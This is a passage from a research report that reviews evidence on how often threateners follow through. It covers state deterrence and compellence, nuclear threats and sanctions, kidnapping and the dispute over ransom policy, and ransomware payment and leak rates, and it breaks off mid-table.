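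According to *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history but accepted only 10 of the cases as genuine. They found at most two deterrence successes among them, so the challenger went ahead at least 80% of the time. Huth and Russett had taken statements and troop movements as evidence that a state might attack, while Lebow and Stein wanted stronger historical evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender to resist. A rule like theirs excludes many possible bluffs, which are the threats least likely to end in violence. The apparent follow-through rate can therefore double when researchers require stronger evidence that the threatener was serious.

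Neither set of cases closely matches the kidnapper or blackmailer who gains nothing by doing the harm. In Sechser's list, 123 episodes involved a demand for territory or for the withdrawal of troops from it. If the target refuses such a demand, the threatener may still be able to gain the territory by carrying out its threat to use force, as the United States and its allies did when they took Kuwait back from Iraq. The rate of about 40% among states is therefore likely to be too high for threateners who can only hurt someone.

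### Why stronger threateners fail more often

Surprisingly, states with larger military budgets or nuclear weapons do worse. One reason may be that weaker opponents who expect to lose give in before anyone makes an explicit threat, or avoid the dispute altogether. The remaining opponents would then be unusually determined.

Fearon's crisis model, described earlier, predicts the same for deterrent threats. In an invented example, 100 states are tempted to attack a great power's ally. Twenty are determined and 80 are opportunists.

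| | Great power's resolve in doubt | Great power's resolve well known |
|---|---|---|
| States that start a crisis | 100 | 20 |
| Back down when the great power threatens war | 80 | 10 |
| Attack anyway | 20 | 10 |
| Recorded success rate of the great power's threat | 80% | 50% |

When the great power's resolve is in doubt, every tempted state starts a challenge, and the opportunists retreat when the threat surprises them. When its resolve is well known, the opportunists never start one, so the great power threatens only the determined states. The threat stops half of them, more than it did when resolve was in doubt, and there are half as many attacks. Yet its recorded success rate is lower, because the record omits the 80 states that were deterred from the outset.

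Fearon used this selection effect to explain the disagreement over the 58 crises. By leaving out threats that did not look credible, Lebow and Stein kept the crises in which both sides were most committed. They had blamed the failed threats on psychological bias, but a threat made at the last moment should fail most often in such crises even if leaders are perfectly rational.

The same effect makes it harder to use the 41% estimate as a forecast. If targets with little at stake tend to concede after a private hint, the remaining explicit threats come from disputes in which both sides care a great deal. Follow-through should be more common in those disputes than it would be if states made threats at random.

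Another explanation is that a state that gives in to a powerful neighbour may gain a reputation for yielding and so invite further demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that a threatener could compensate for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but that strong states tend to underestimate how much compensation the target needs. It uses the example of the 1939 crisis in which Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and the Soviet Union invaded.

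*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that states gave in more readily when they did not expect further challenges. According to Terpstra, threats in this study also succeeded more often when a sea separated the two states. Britain could give in to Iceland in their fishing disputes, the Cod Wars, without worrying much about what Iceland would demand next. China had more reason to fear further demands from Japan, and it resisted 15 of Japan's 19 threats between 1928 and 1937.

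These findings weaken the earlier argument that threateners benefit from a reputation for following through. Targets have a stronger reason to refuse if they know more threats are coming. Japan made more threats than any other state on Sechser's list, but they did not make China compliant.

### Audience costs

If leaders who back down face heavy audience costs at home, threats by democracies should be more credible, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. In Sechser's list, threats by democracies succeeded slightly less often than threats by other states. Two earlier studies had found an advantage for democracies, but they used general collections of international crises. According to *Standoffs*, only about 15% of the crises in one such collection and barely 10% of the disputes in another contain a coercive threat.

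Terpstra offers an explanation that would preserve part of the theory. A democratic leader's words might be more credible than a dictator's, but democracies tend to accompany them with weaker military signals, which might cancel the advantage. In 73.9% of their threats, democracies either mobilised no troops or relied at least partly on air power, compared with 42.9% for other states. Aircraft are cheaper to send than ground troops and put fewer lives at risk, so they are weaker evidence of resolve.

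Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the seizure of American hostages in Iran, and found hardly any evidence of them. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves to carrying them out. President Carter, for example, warned Iran of "grave consequences" if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, but did not say what they would be. After a vague threat, a government can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind it had warned against, or that a small measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, was the punishment it had promised.

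Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about the results of a policy than about whether the leader had kept a threat. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where backing down seemed to hurt the leader, the public had usually wanted a tough policy from the start, so it might have punished any retreat, even without an earlier threat.

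The best reply, from the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, is that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders will avoid threats they might have to abandon. The costs will then influence which threats leaders make but will hardly ever appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy. It is hard to settle the point from history alone, so other researchers have turned to survey experiments with imaginary presidents.

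Evidence about bluffing may matter more for estimating harm. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, on which Snyder and Borghard rely, found that pure bluffs were extremely rare. Leaders who issued an unambiguous ultimatum were almost always resolved to fight, and some wanted an excuse to attack. If so, many states that carried out threats had been announcing wars they were already willing to fight. A rule that stopped states from making threats would not have prevented those wars, and might have denied the target a last chance to avoid them.

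A target may also refuse to give in to a threat it believes. Chamberlain's case studies suggest that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the United States to use some force, but thought it would "drop a few bombs and go home". Sechser notes that President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya in 2011, so Gaddafi had good reason to expect a limited war. More credible threats would not prevent such a refusal, because the target doubts only how much harm the threatener is prepared to do.

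### Nuclear threats

States with nuclear weapons rarely threaten to use them to extract a concession. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count ten such threats in nine cases since 1945. In two of these cases, the threat was so obscure or badly executed that it barely qualifies. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, which end in 2001, contain 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states, so most of those 50 did not invoke nuclear weapons.

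Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state in a crisis. One camp argues that a nuclear arsenal affects every crisis, even if nobody mentions it. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a state was more likely to prevail in a crisis if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not. Matthew Kroenig found that when both sides had them, the one with more tended to prevail.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann found that compellent threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those by other states, even after allowing for selection effects. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing a city or province intact, and that a state that used them to win a dispute would face sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it. Because the threatening state's own survival is rarely at stake, its possible gains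 would seldom justify those consequences.

Downes and Glaser object that both camps draw conclusions about nuclear threats from cases that mostly contain none. They count ten nuclear threats, three of which plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They distinguish crises in which the target could foresee a nuclear threat from those in which it could not. A target that foresaw the danger and stayed in the dispute has already taken the weapons into account, so the number of weapons should not decide the outcome. Japan could not have foreseen the threat because it had not known that the bomb existed.

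Ten cases are too few to settle the dispute. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so none of the seven threats that failed led to a nuclear attack. Zero out of seven is still compatible with a true follow-through rate of up to about 35%. Japan also fits awkwardly among the successes, because it surrendered only after the United States had destroyed two of its cities.

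This record only partly fits the bluffing model. The follow-through rate is low, as the model implies for grave threats, but leaders have made very few nuclear threats, whereas the model implies many bluffs. The model assumes that bluffing carries little risk. *Standoffs* describes a strong reluctance among officials, especially in the United States, even to suggest nuclear escalation, and a general dislike of steps that could make a crisis hard to control. If leaders see a nuclear bluff as dangerous in itself, few will try one. Reluctance to make threats may then have protected civilians as much as reluctance to carry them out. A threatener without such reluctance could produce a very different record.

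### Economic sanctions

Sanctions should be a good source of follow-through rates, because a few governments and organisations threaten them often. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset records threats as well as the sanctions that followed. *Post-Cold War Sanctioning by the EU, the US, and the UN* (Weber and Schneider, 2020) introduces a successor that draws on this dataset and contains 326 cases from 1989 to 2015. These include sanctions that were only threatened as well as those that were imposed, so one cannot tell from the total how often senders followed through or how often targets gave in.

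The share of cases that end in sanctions would be a poor substitute for the follow-through rate, which is the share of refused threats that senders carry out. Suppose that senders imposed sanctions in 60 of 100 cases, 20 of them without warning. In the other 40 cases the sender made a threat but imposed nothing, in 25 of them because the target had given in. Targets therefore refused 55 threats, of which senders carried out 40 and dropped 15. The follow-through rate is 73%, although only 60% of all cases ended in sanctions. A useful count has to record whether there was a threat and what the target did before the sender acted.

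### How far civilians are third parties

A threat between states targets a government, but most of the people who would suffer are its soldiers and citizens. Civilians are in much the same position as the client whose savings Bob managed.

Some governments can ignore their citizens' losses more easily than others. Terpstra summarises research arguing that leaders of non-democracies need the support of only a small group and can shift the burden of war onto everyone else. Such a leader may refuse a demand that the population would rather meet than be attacked. Autocracies were the target in 104 of Sechser's 210 episodes, and democracies in only 50. So in many of these episodes, the people deciding whether to refuse may have had relatively little to lose.

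Threats between states also differ in how much they rely on harming civilians. A state that threatens to seize a province relies on its ability to take the land, and harm to the inhabitants is mostly a side effect. A threat to destroy a capital city unless the target gives up a province is much closer to hostage-taking, because the leverage comes from the harm to the inhabitants. Broad economic sanctions can work in a similar way if they put pressure on a government by making its population poorer.

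Sechser's data record only whether the target lost at least 100 people, without separating civilians from soldiers. A border battle with 100 dead therefore counts the same as a war with a million dead. Even with an accurate follow-through rate, the data cannot be used to work out the total harm or how much civilians suffered.

Sometimes the threatener cares more about the target's civilians than the target does. Sechser cites an argument by Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman that because the United States is reluctant to kill civilians, its opponents can hamper American attacks by putting civilians in harm's way. A threatener's concern for civilians may make it less likely to follow through, but that concern also gives the target a reason to endanger its own people.

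## Records of hostage-taking and kidnapping

Hostage-takers threaten one person to change what someone else does, so their record is more direct evidence about threats against third parties than the record of states is. The 1979 United Nations convention against hostage-taking defines a hostage as a person whose captor threatens to kill, injure or continue to detain them in order to compel somebody else to act or hold back. The convention uses "third party" for the government or family under pressure, which this report calls the target, while this report uses "third party" for the hostage.

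A captor who keeps a hostage for another year after the demands are refused is carrying out part of the threat without having to make a new decision. Studies that count only killings therefore understate how often refusal leads to harm.

Most studies also cover only a small and unusual group of victims. The two main databases of Western hostages each contain fewer than 1,500 people over about 15 years, while terrorists carried out 1,202 kidnappings and hostage-takings in 2016 alone, according to PRI (2017), an American public radio organisation. *Terrorist Hostage-Taking in Civil War* (Welsh, 2023) found that 82.3% of hostage-taking attacks in civil wars involved local civilians.

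### What the main studies counted

*Numbered Lives* (Jenkins, Johnson and Ronfeldt, 1977), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined 77 international hostage episodes. According to Mullen's master's thesis, *Terrorist Kidnappings for Ransom* (2015), it found that kidnappers had about an even chance of winning some or all of their demands, and about 80% escaped punishment.

Economists later used ITERATE, a database of international terrorist incidents that begins in 1968. *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) covers 1,448 of its events from 1978 to 2005, made up of 1,052 kidnappings, 273 hijackings and 123 sieges. In the average country and year, 33% of events led to negotiations, and in 16% the hostage-takers got at least part of what they wanted.

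*Terrorist Success in Hostage-Taking Incidents* (Sandler and Scott, 1987) used two measures of how the captors fared, and *Hostage Taking* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2009) applied them to later incidents. "Logistical success" means that the terrorists completed the mission as planned, and "negotiation success" means that they received some of their initial demands. An incident can count as a success on both measures even if the hostages died. A low rate of negotiation success shows that targets usually refuse, but not how refusal affected the hostages.

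Two later databases track individual hostages. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a study from the US military academy at West Point, covers 1,485 Westerners kidnapped by non-state groups between 2001 and 2015. Jihadist groups held 399 of them. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. Captors murdered 90 of them, or 8%.

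That 8% is a share of all hostages, including those whose families or governments paid, so the follow-through rate must be higher. Neither database can give that rate directly. Loertscher and Milton did not try hard to record ransoms because the available information was so unreliable, and governments that pay usually deny it.

*2025 Hostage and Wrongful Detainee Landscape* (Richards, 2025), the newest annual count, covers only Americans. It found that non-state groups held eight Americans at some point in 2025. They took only one of the eight that year, three came home, and none died. Foreign governments wrongfully held another 66. The count excludes criminal kidnappings for ransom, but it shows how much the problem has changed since the beheadings of 2014. A government that jails a foreigner on a pretext can apply pressure through continued detention alone.

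### How hostages die

Loertscher and Milton's figures allow a rough division of the deaths among Westerners in jihadist hands.

| Cause of death | Hostages |
|---|---|
| Execution by the captors | About 60 |
| Rescue attempt | 8 |
| Other causes, mainly illness or military strikes on the group | 6 |

Executions therefore make up about four in five deaths. The proportions were almost the reverse in the 1970s. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports that rescue attempts accounted for 79% of hostage deaths in the earlier RAND study. Sieges probably explain part of the difference, since Loertscher and Milton counted only kidnappings. In a siege, police know where the hostages are and can storm the building, whereas kidnappers hide their captives.

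Rescue attempts are still dangerous. Eight of the 42 Western hostages in attempted rescues from jihadists died (19%), compared with 4 of 86 (5%) in attempted rescues from all other captors. New America describes a 2014 American raid in Yemen in which Pierre Korkie, a South African hostage, died hours before his captors were due to release him for a $200,000 ransom.

It is hard to say whether hostage deaths during rescue attempts count as follow-through. A captor who shoots a hostage as soldiers approach may be carrying out a threat to kill hostages if attacked, which is separate from the original demand for money or the release of prisoners. When a soldier's bullet kills a hostage, no threat has been carried out. The totals count both kinds of death together.

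The 60 or so executions are also hard to interpret, because some captors never meant to bargain. IIASA (2009), a policy brief from an Austrian research institute, distinguishes kidnappers who want to trade their captives from terrorists who see any negotiation as a betrayal. Loertscher and Milton concluded that jihadists had held some hostages purely for propaganda. The Islamic State's forerunners in Iraq executed seven American soldiers, whom they were unlikely to release on any terms. Jenkins adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

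Local hostages may die for different reasons. Welsh studied killings by the Islamic State in Iraq and found that the group was more likely to kill hostages it accused of undermining its rule than those it had taken for other purposes. If the group had warned people not to work against it, it was carrying out a deterrent threat when it killed them, but against the people it had threatened rather than a third party. A researcher who recorded these deaths as the result of unpaid ransoms would overstate the danger of refusing to pay.

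### Refused demands and deadlines

American cases give the best rough estimate of the follow-through rate, because the US government usually refused captors' demands. Jihadists executed 18 of the 38 Americans they held, or 47%. That would be the follow-through rate if every case had involved a refused demand. The estimate would be lower if it excluded hostages whom the captors would have killed anyway, and higher if it excluded those who escaped, or whom soldiers freed, before the captors had decided whether to kill them.

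Other groups executed 19 of 128 American hostages, or 15%. This probably understates how often these groups carried out their threats when they weren't paid, since families and employers often paid them even though the government did not.

Individual cases show how much outcomes varied after a clear refusal. The table lists eight that Jenkins describes.

| Hostage | Refused demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
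| American public safety adviser, Uruguay, 1970 | Release of 150 prisoners | Killed after ten days |
| American agricultural adviser, Uruguay, 1970 | The same 150 prisoners | Freed after seven months, following a heart attack |
| British ambassador, Uruguay, 1971 | Release of prisoners | Freed after eight months, reportedly for a secret payment |
| Four American airmen, Turkey, 1971 | 400,000 dollars | Freed when the kidnappers fled |
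| Two Americans and a Belgian, Sudan, 1973 | Release of prisoners in several countries | Killed within hours of a public refusal |
| Head of the German employers' confederation, 1977 | Release of four prisoners | Killed after three of the four died in prison |
| Aldo Moro, former Italian prime minister, 1978 | Release of 13 prisoners | Killed |
| American general, Italy, 1981 | Not specified | Rescued after 42 days |

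Captors killed hostages in four of the eight cases. These cases are famous, so the rate across all cases could be quite different. Other events often intervened between the refusal and the harm. The kidnappers in Uruguay made a single threat against two advisers and carried it out against only one of them.

There is even less evidence about deadlines. Matthew Fields, a former London police negotiator, analysed 51 proof-of-life videos for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The videos showed 62 hostages. His article gives the share of videos with a deadline as 20% in one table and 45% in another, and neither table shows what happened after the deadlines passed. All the hostages shown kneeling later died, but they made up only 14% of the sample, fewer than ten people.

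Of the Westerners executed by jihadists, 73% were killed in their first 30 days of captivity. A third of the cases that ended in that period ended in execution. Of those that ended later in the first year, 5% ended in execution and 77% in release. This is indirect evidence that captors usually preferred a deal once a hostage had survived the first weeks, whatever deadlines they had set. But many of the early killings came too soon for serious bargaining, which again suggests that some captors had little interest in an answer.

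Fields concluded that the longer captors hold hostages, the more likely they are to release them. This is partly a selection effect, because hostages who die in the first week cannot become long-term captives. The pattern also doesn't hold beyond a year in Loertscher and Milton's data, where 17% of cases that long ended in execution and only 43% in release. They suggest this is because feeding and guarding a captive becomes a burden.

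A captor may also have an unannounced deadline. In 1981 the Venice branch of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped an executive of the company Montedison, made no demands and killed him on the 47th day. When the same branch kidnapped an American general six months later, Jenkins, who had worked on the first case, assumed the same 47-day limit. Italian commandos freed the general on the 42nd day.

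### Political and commercial kidnappers

Captors who want money rarely kill. In Loertscher and Milton's data, pirates released 93% of their Western hostages, tribal groups 92%, and jihadists 63%. Tribal groups often wanted a relative released from prison, which a local government could arrange.

The gap seems to depend more on whether a group wants to sell its hostages than on its ideology. Mullen studied 1,004 hostages for whom terrorist groups had demanded a ransom between 1970 and 2013. Captors released about 80% of them, and religious groups were no more likely to kill than secular ones. Loertscher and Milton found no case in which Boko Haram or Jabhat al-Nusra, both jihadist groups, had executed a Westerner. The Islamic State and its forerunners executed 45% of their Western hostages, excluding a few mass abductions.

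Kidnappers who make their living from ransoms need a reputation for releasing people after payment. A family has usually never dealt with a kidnapper before and has no way to check that reputation, but insurers can because they see many cases.

Jenkins helped set up such a service at Kroll, an investigations firm that handled kidnappings for customers of the insurance company AIG. In the 1990s his team responded to a new kidnapping about every two weeks, and at one point it was handling nine ransom negotiations. Some consultancies kept databases of demands, bargaining tactics, lengths of captivity, final payments and outcomes. A negotiator with such records can tell a family whether an offer is normal and whether kidnappers in that area keep their word.

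The economist Anja Shortland argues that insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London, in effect regulate the market for kidnap ransoms. Their negotiators bargain slowly even when the family could pay at once, because a quick, large payment would raise the ransom demanded for the next hostage. Kidnappers get a fairly predictable income as long as they return people alive, which gives them little reason to kill.

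Governments are less dependable partners. Faure (2015), an account of negotiating with terrorists, notes that the authorities may pay in counterfeit money or hand over equipment that doesn't work. This may save one hostage, but it gives kidnappers a reason to distrust the next offer. Terrorists often demand things governments normally cannot grant, such as weapons or a public apology, so there may be no deal that both sides prefer to a killing.

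The low death rate among commercial kidnappings doesn't prove that insurance keeps hostages alive. Loertscher and Milton did not record which hostages were insured, and pirates would have reason to keep valuable crews alive even without insurance. Insurance may also encourage kidnapping by making more money available for ransoms. In Argentina in the 1970s, ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions after foreign companies began to pay, and demand for kidnap insurance grew with them. Argentina's guerrillas could raise a million dollars from a single kidnapping, while Uruguay's needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

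Commercial kidnappers can also turn violent to protect their business. Felix Batista, an American who had negotiated many ransoms in Mexico, disappeared there after giving a seminar on avoiding abduction. Colleagues presumed that kidnappers had murdered him and took the killing as a warning not to resist. If they were right, the kidnappers killed him to protect their reputation.

Killing a hostage can itself benefit a political group by attracting recruits, publicity and attention from governments. But the Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, several of them reportedly for ransom. For most of these hostages, the group apparently valued a ransom more than an execution.

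The target's response also depends on who the victim is. Welsh found, using data from the Philippines, that governments were more likely to negotiate for high-profile hostages than for others. An unknown villager is closer to the stranger in the earlier example, whose loss matters little to the target.

### The dispute over refusing concessions

The American policy of refusing concessions to hostage-takers began almost by accident. In March 1973, Palestinian militants seized diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan, and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) describes President Nixon's refusal at a press conference as seemingly off the cuff. The militants heard the news and killed three hostages within hours. Nixon's refusal became general policy, and officials later defended it as a way to deter kidnappers.

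New America found that the American policy of refusing concessions to kidnappers was dangerous for hostages and had no visible benefit. Among hostages held by jihadists, 81% of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons, whose government also refuses concessions. Despite the policy, kidnappers had taken 225 Americans since 2001, more than any other nationality in the database, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons.

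Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reached the opposite conclusion about deterrence. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, such as France, Italy and Canada. Their statistical model estimates how the number of kidnappings changes when terrorists win concessions, while allowing the underlying rate to jump at certain dates. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries.

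Both findings can be true, because New America compared the number of victims from different countries, while Brandt and colleagues estimated how many victims there would have been under another policy. Americans could be the most common victims and still be safer from kidnapping than they would be if their government paid ransoms.

New America's comparison also doesn't adjust for how many citizens of each country were exposed to kidnapping, and nobody seems to have good figures for this. If three times as many Americans as Italians worked in dangerous places, 225 American hostages and 148 Italian ones would mean that each Italian there ran about twice the risk.

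Both could also be right if, as Loertscher and Milton concluded, kidnappers often seize whoever is available and may learn the victim's nationality only afterwards. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, similarly found that relatively few of the 159 foreigners abducted in Iraq between April and August 2004 came from countries in the American-led coalition.

Suppose kidnappers meet Western travellers at random and learn their nationality only after seizing them. Four in five travellers come from countries that pay a million dollars for each hostage, and the rest come from countries that pay nothing. A captive is then worth 800,000 dollars on average. If an abduction costs the kidnappers 500,000 dollars, they will seize anyone they can. Travellers from countries that refuse to pay will be as likely to be kidnapped as the others, even though only the other countries' ransoms make kidnapping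 profitable. Kidnapping stops being profitable only when fewer than half of travellers come from countries that pay. Until then, a country that refuses on its own puts its hostages at greater risk without making anyone less likely to be kidnapped.

This cannot fully reconcile the studies, because Brandt and colleagues also argue that American and British refusals protected Americans and Britons in particular. That could be true only if at least some kidnappers choose victims by nationality.

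Each result has other possible explanations. Jihadists had strong reasons to kill Americans whatever the ransom policy, since the United States was fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan and later bombed them in Syria. But al-Qaeda's North African branch named France as its main enemy, and jihadists still released 69% of their French hostages.

The closest comparison is between Federico Motka, an Italian, and David Haines, a Briton, whom the Islamic State captured together and held in the same prison in Syria. It released Motka in May 2014 and beheaded Haines four months later. The two men also had the same occupation, so their governments' different ransom policies are a natural explanation for the different outcomes. However, American air strikes against the group began between the two dates, which may have made it less willing to release a citizen of an allied country.

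The outcomes may also depend on each other. Jenkins notes that a group holding people of several nationalities may kill some of them to increase its leverage over the other hostages' governments. If so, the executions of Americans helped make the threats against Europeans believable, and the high release rate among Europeans is partly a result of those killings. Other countries would then not all be able to achieve that rate simply by paying ransoms.

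New America also points to France, which took a harder line after a failed rescue raid in 2010. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid began. This evidence is weak because the numbers are small, France still paid some ransoms, and it went to war with jihadists in Mali in 2013.

Mullen found that non-payment raised the chance that captors would kill a hostage more than any other factor in her analysis. But her data only separate known ransom payments from all other cases, so a hostage who dies on the second day counts as unpaid even if the family was collecting the money. Some of the apparent effect of refusing to pay may therefore reflect early deaths that prevented payment.

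The estimates of Brandt and colleagues have a similar problem. A group that is growing stronger may win more concessions and kidnap more people without one causing the other. Jenkins notes that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

The groups of countries also differ less than their labels suggest. Between 2001 and 2013, hostage-takers won concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages and 23.8% of cases with hostages from the ten paying countries. Before 2001, the American figure was 23.1%, slightly above the 20.2% for the paying countries. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon, while the kidnappers there seized new hostages to trade.

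Arin and colleagues also found that hostage-taking rose with negotiation. At the average rate, a 1% increase in negotiation was associated with an increase of about 0.72% in their index of hostage-taking, which combines events, deaths and hostages. Successful negotiations had a smaller effect than negotiations in general, so the concession itself may not be what encourages terrorists. In the monthly figures for individual countries, hostage-taking rose after negotiations in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

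Refusing to pay doesn't necessarily save lives, even at the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, which implies 187 kidnappings under a policy of paying for every 100 under a policy of refusal. Jihadists executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of the others. At those rates, refusal leads to 47 executions and payment to about 22. Refusal would lead to fewer deaths only if it raised each hostage's risk by less than a factor of 1.87. The observed factor is 3.9, so for refusal to save lives, hostility and other differences must have more than doubled the American death rate on their own.

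The calculation leaves out two harms of paying. Another 87 people would be held captive, and the ransoms would buy weapons that kill people whom hostage databases don't count. A government might reasonably refuse to pay because of these harms. But the evidence that refusal endangers the hostage is stronger than the evidence that it protects other travellers.

### Laws against paying

A government can refuse to pay ransoms itself and still let families pay them. The United States has mostly done this, although officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could be prosecuted for paying. President Obama said in 2015 that the government would not prosecute families who paid.

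Italy, where criminal gangs carried out most of the 487 ransom kidnappings between 1970 and 1982, went further. The government outlawed ransom payments, froze bank accounts in some cases and banned Italian insurers from selling kidnap cover. Freezing a family's assets forces it to commit to not paying, which should discourage kidnappers who know about the freeze.

In practice the commitment was incomplete. According to Jenkins, families who worked with the police could still negotiate a ransom, so kidnappers could still hope for money. Families also had a reason not to report the crime, since they might lose access to their savings if they did. The law was aimed partly at wealthy people who staged their own kidnappings to evade taxes and currency controls.

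Jenkins found that the bans on ransom payments in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect, but their effect would be hard to measure. If families stop reporting kidnappings, the recorded number falls even when the real number doesn't. The cases that reach the police may also be the ones that have gone badly, which would raise the recorded death rate. The effect of proposed bans on ransomware payments would be hard to measure for the same reasons. Britain chose a narrower rule that stops insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists.

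Jenkins thought that arresting kidnappers mattered more than any policy on ransoms. In the United States, families continued to pay ransoms after the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby, but federal agents used the negotiations to trace the kidnappers. Arrest rates approached 100%, and professional criminals largely gave up kidnapping. Families could therefore protect hostages by paying, while the state made the threat unprofitable.

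That approach depends on police being able to reach the kidnappers, which they often can't do in a civil war. Killing terrorists may be a poor substitute, since Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among them generally did not reduce kidnappings. Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina crushed their kidnapping groups in the 1970s, but they used torture and arbitrary arrest. Argentina's military government targeted all its opponents, so many people who had nothing to do with the kidnappings also suffered.

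## Records of ransomware and other extortion

Publishing a company's stolen files takes almost no money or effort, whereas a kidnapper has to hide, feed and guard a captive. A criminal who steals files can also threaten many companies at once, sometimes with AI systems doing part of the work. If threateners hold back mainly because following through takes too much money or effort, online extortionists should carry out a larger share of refused threats than kidnappers or states do.

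### How double extortion works

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. In November 2019 a gang called Maze added a second threat, to publish the victim's data. Maze published data from victims who did not pay and claimed to delete the data of those who did, according to *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023). Other gangs copied this method, known as double extortion.

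Attackers first get into an organisation's network, often with a stolen password or by telephoning an employee and posing as the IT department. They move from machine to machine, copy files to their own servers and encrypt the originals, along with any backups they can reach. A note on the screen directs the organisation to a chat page, where the attackers name a price and a deadline and may decrypt a few files to prove they can. If the talks fail, the attackers usually name the organisation on their leak site, a dark web page that lists their victims. They publish the data after a further delay, according to Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues in *What To Do Against Ransomware*.

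Several people may share the work of a ransomware attack. LockBit, once among the largest gangs, rented its software to "affiliates", who broke into networks and bargained with victims. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, describes how affiliates passed 20% of each ransom to LockBit's operator, who alone could release the decryption key.

In double extortion, attackers threaten both to withhold the decryption key and to publish stolen files. They can carry out the first threat just by keeping the key, which leaves the organisation without its files unless it has backups. Most of that harm falls on the organisation, although a hospital's patients may suffer as soon as its computers stop working, before the hospital has refused to pay. Publishing the files takes a further act. It may embarrass the organisation, but it also exposes the employees, customers or patients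 named in the files, who have no part in the negotiation and often don't know it is happening.

### How often victims pay

The best academic figures come from the Netherlands. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, combined police files with those of an incident-response firm, which helps organisations recover from attacks. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives newer figures for its own clients, and TechRadar's *The end of ransomware* reports Coveware's numbers for 2025. Gray and colleagues used a database that someone stole from LockBit and leaked in May 2025. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is the security company Sophos's yearly survey of organisations.

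| Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch organisations | 2019–2022 | 25% |
| LockBit's victims | December 2024–April 2025 | 15% |
| Coveware's clients, all attacks | July–September 2025 | 23% |
| Coveware's clients, data theft only | July–September 2025 | 19% |
| Coveware's clients, data theft only | April–June 2026 | 15% |
| Organisations whose files were encrypted, Sophos survey | 2026 report | 48% |

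Sophos's figure is much higher partly because it leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything. Even a single set of records can give very different rates. In the LockBit leak, Compass Security's *LockBit Breach* (2025) counted 16 payments in 208 chats, or 8%. Gray and colleagues removed duplicates and test entries and found 18 payments among 118 victims, or 15%. Among the 81 victims who negotiated, the rate was 22%.

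Organisations seem less willing to pay when the only threat is publication. This fits the earlier example of Bob, who would pay less to protect a client's savings than his own. But another possible reason is that a company can test a decryption key it buys, whereas it has only the criminals' promise that they will delete its data. In *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, an Australian study based on interviews with 33 victims, the vast majority had refused to pay because they distrusted the offenders.

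Threatening to publish stolen data as well as encrypting files may still help attackers. In the Dutch records, 37.5% of victims paid when investigators believed that data had been stolen, compared with 28.9% of other victims. Ransom demands were also several times larger in cases of suspected theft, which suggests that gangs stole data mostly from richer organisations. Those organisations might have paid more often anyway.

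One Dutch victim had working backups and paid only to keep its customers' data private. The threat to publish stolen data works because of such concern for third parties. If fewer organisations pay for that reason, gangs may go back to relying on encryption, as Coveware expects according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*. That would protect some people's privacy but disrupt more services.

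### How often gangs publish

Calculating how often gangs carry out their threats requires a list of the organisations that refused to pay and a record of what happened to each one's data. Leak sites do not provide this, because they show many of the threats that gangs carried out but almost none of those they dropped.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using Dutch police reports, matching attacks between 2019 and 2022 with the names on leak sites.

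| Size of company | Attacks reported to police | Also on a leak site |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 48 | 10 (21%) |
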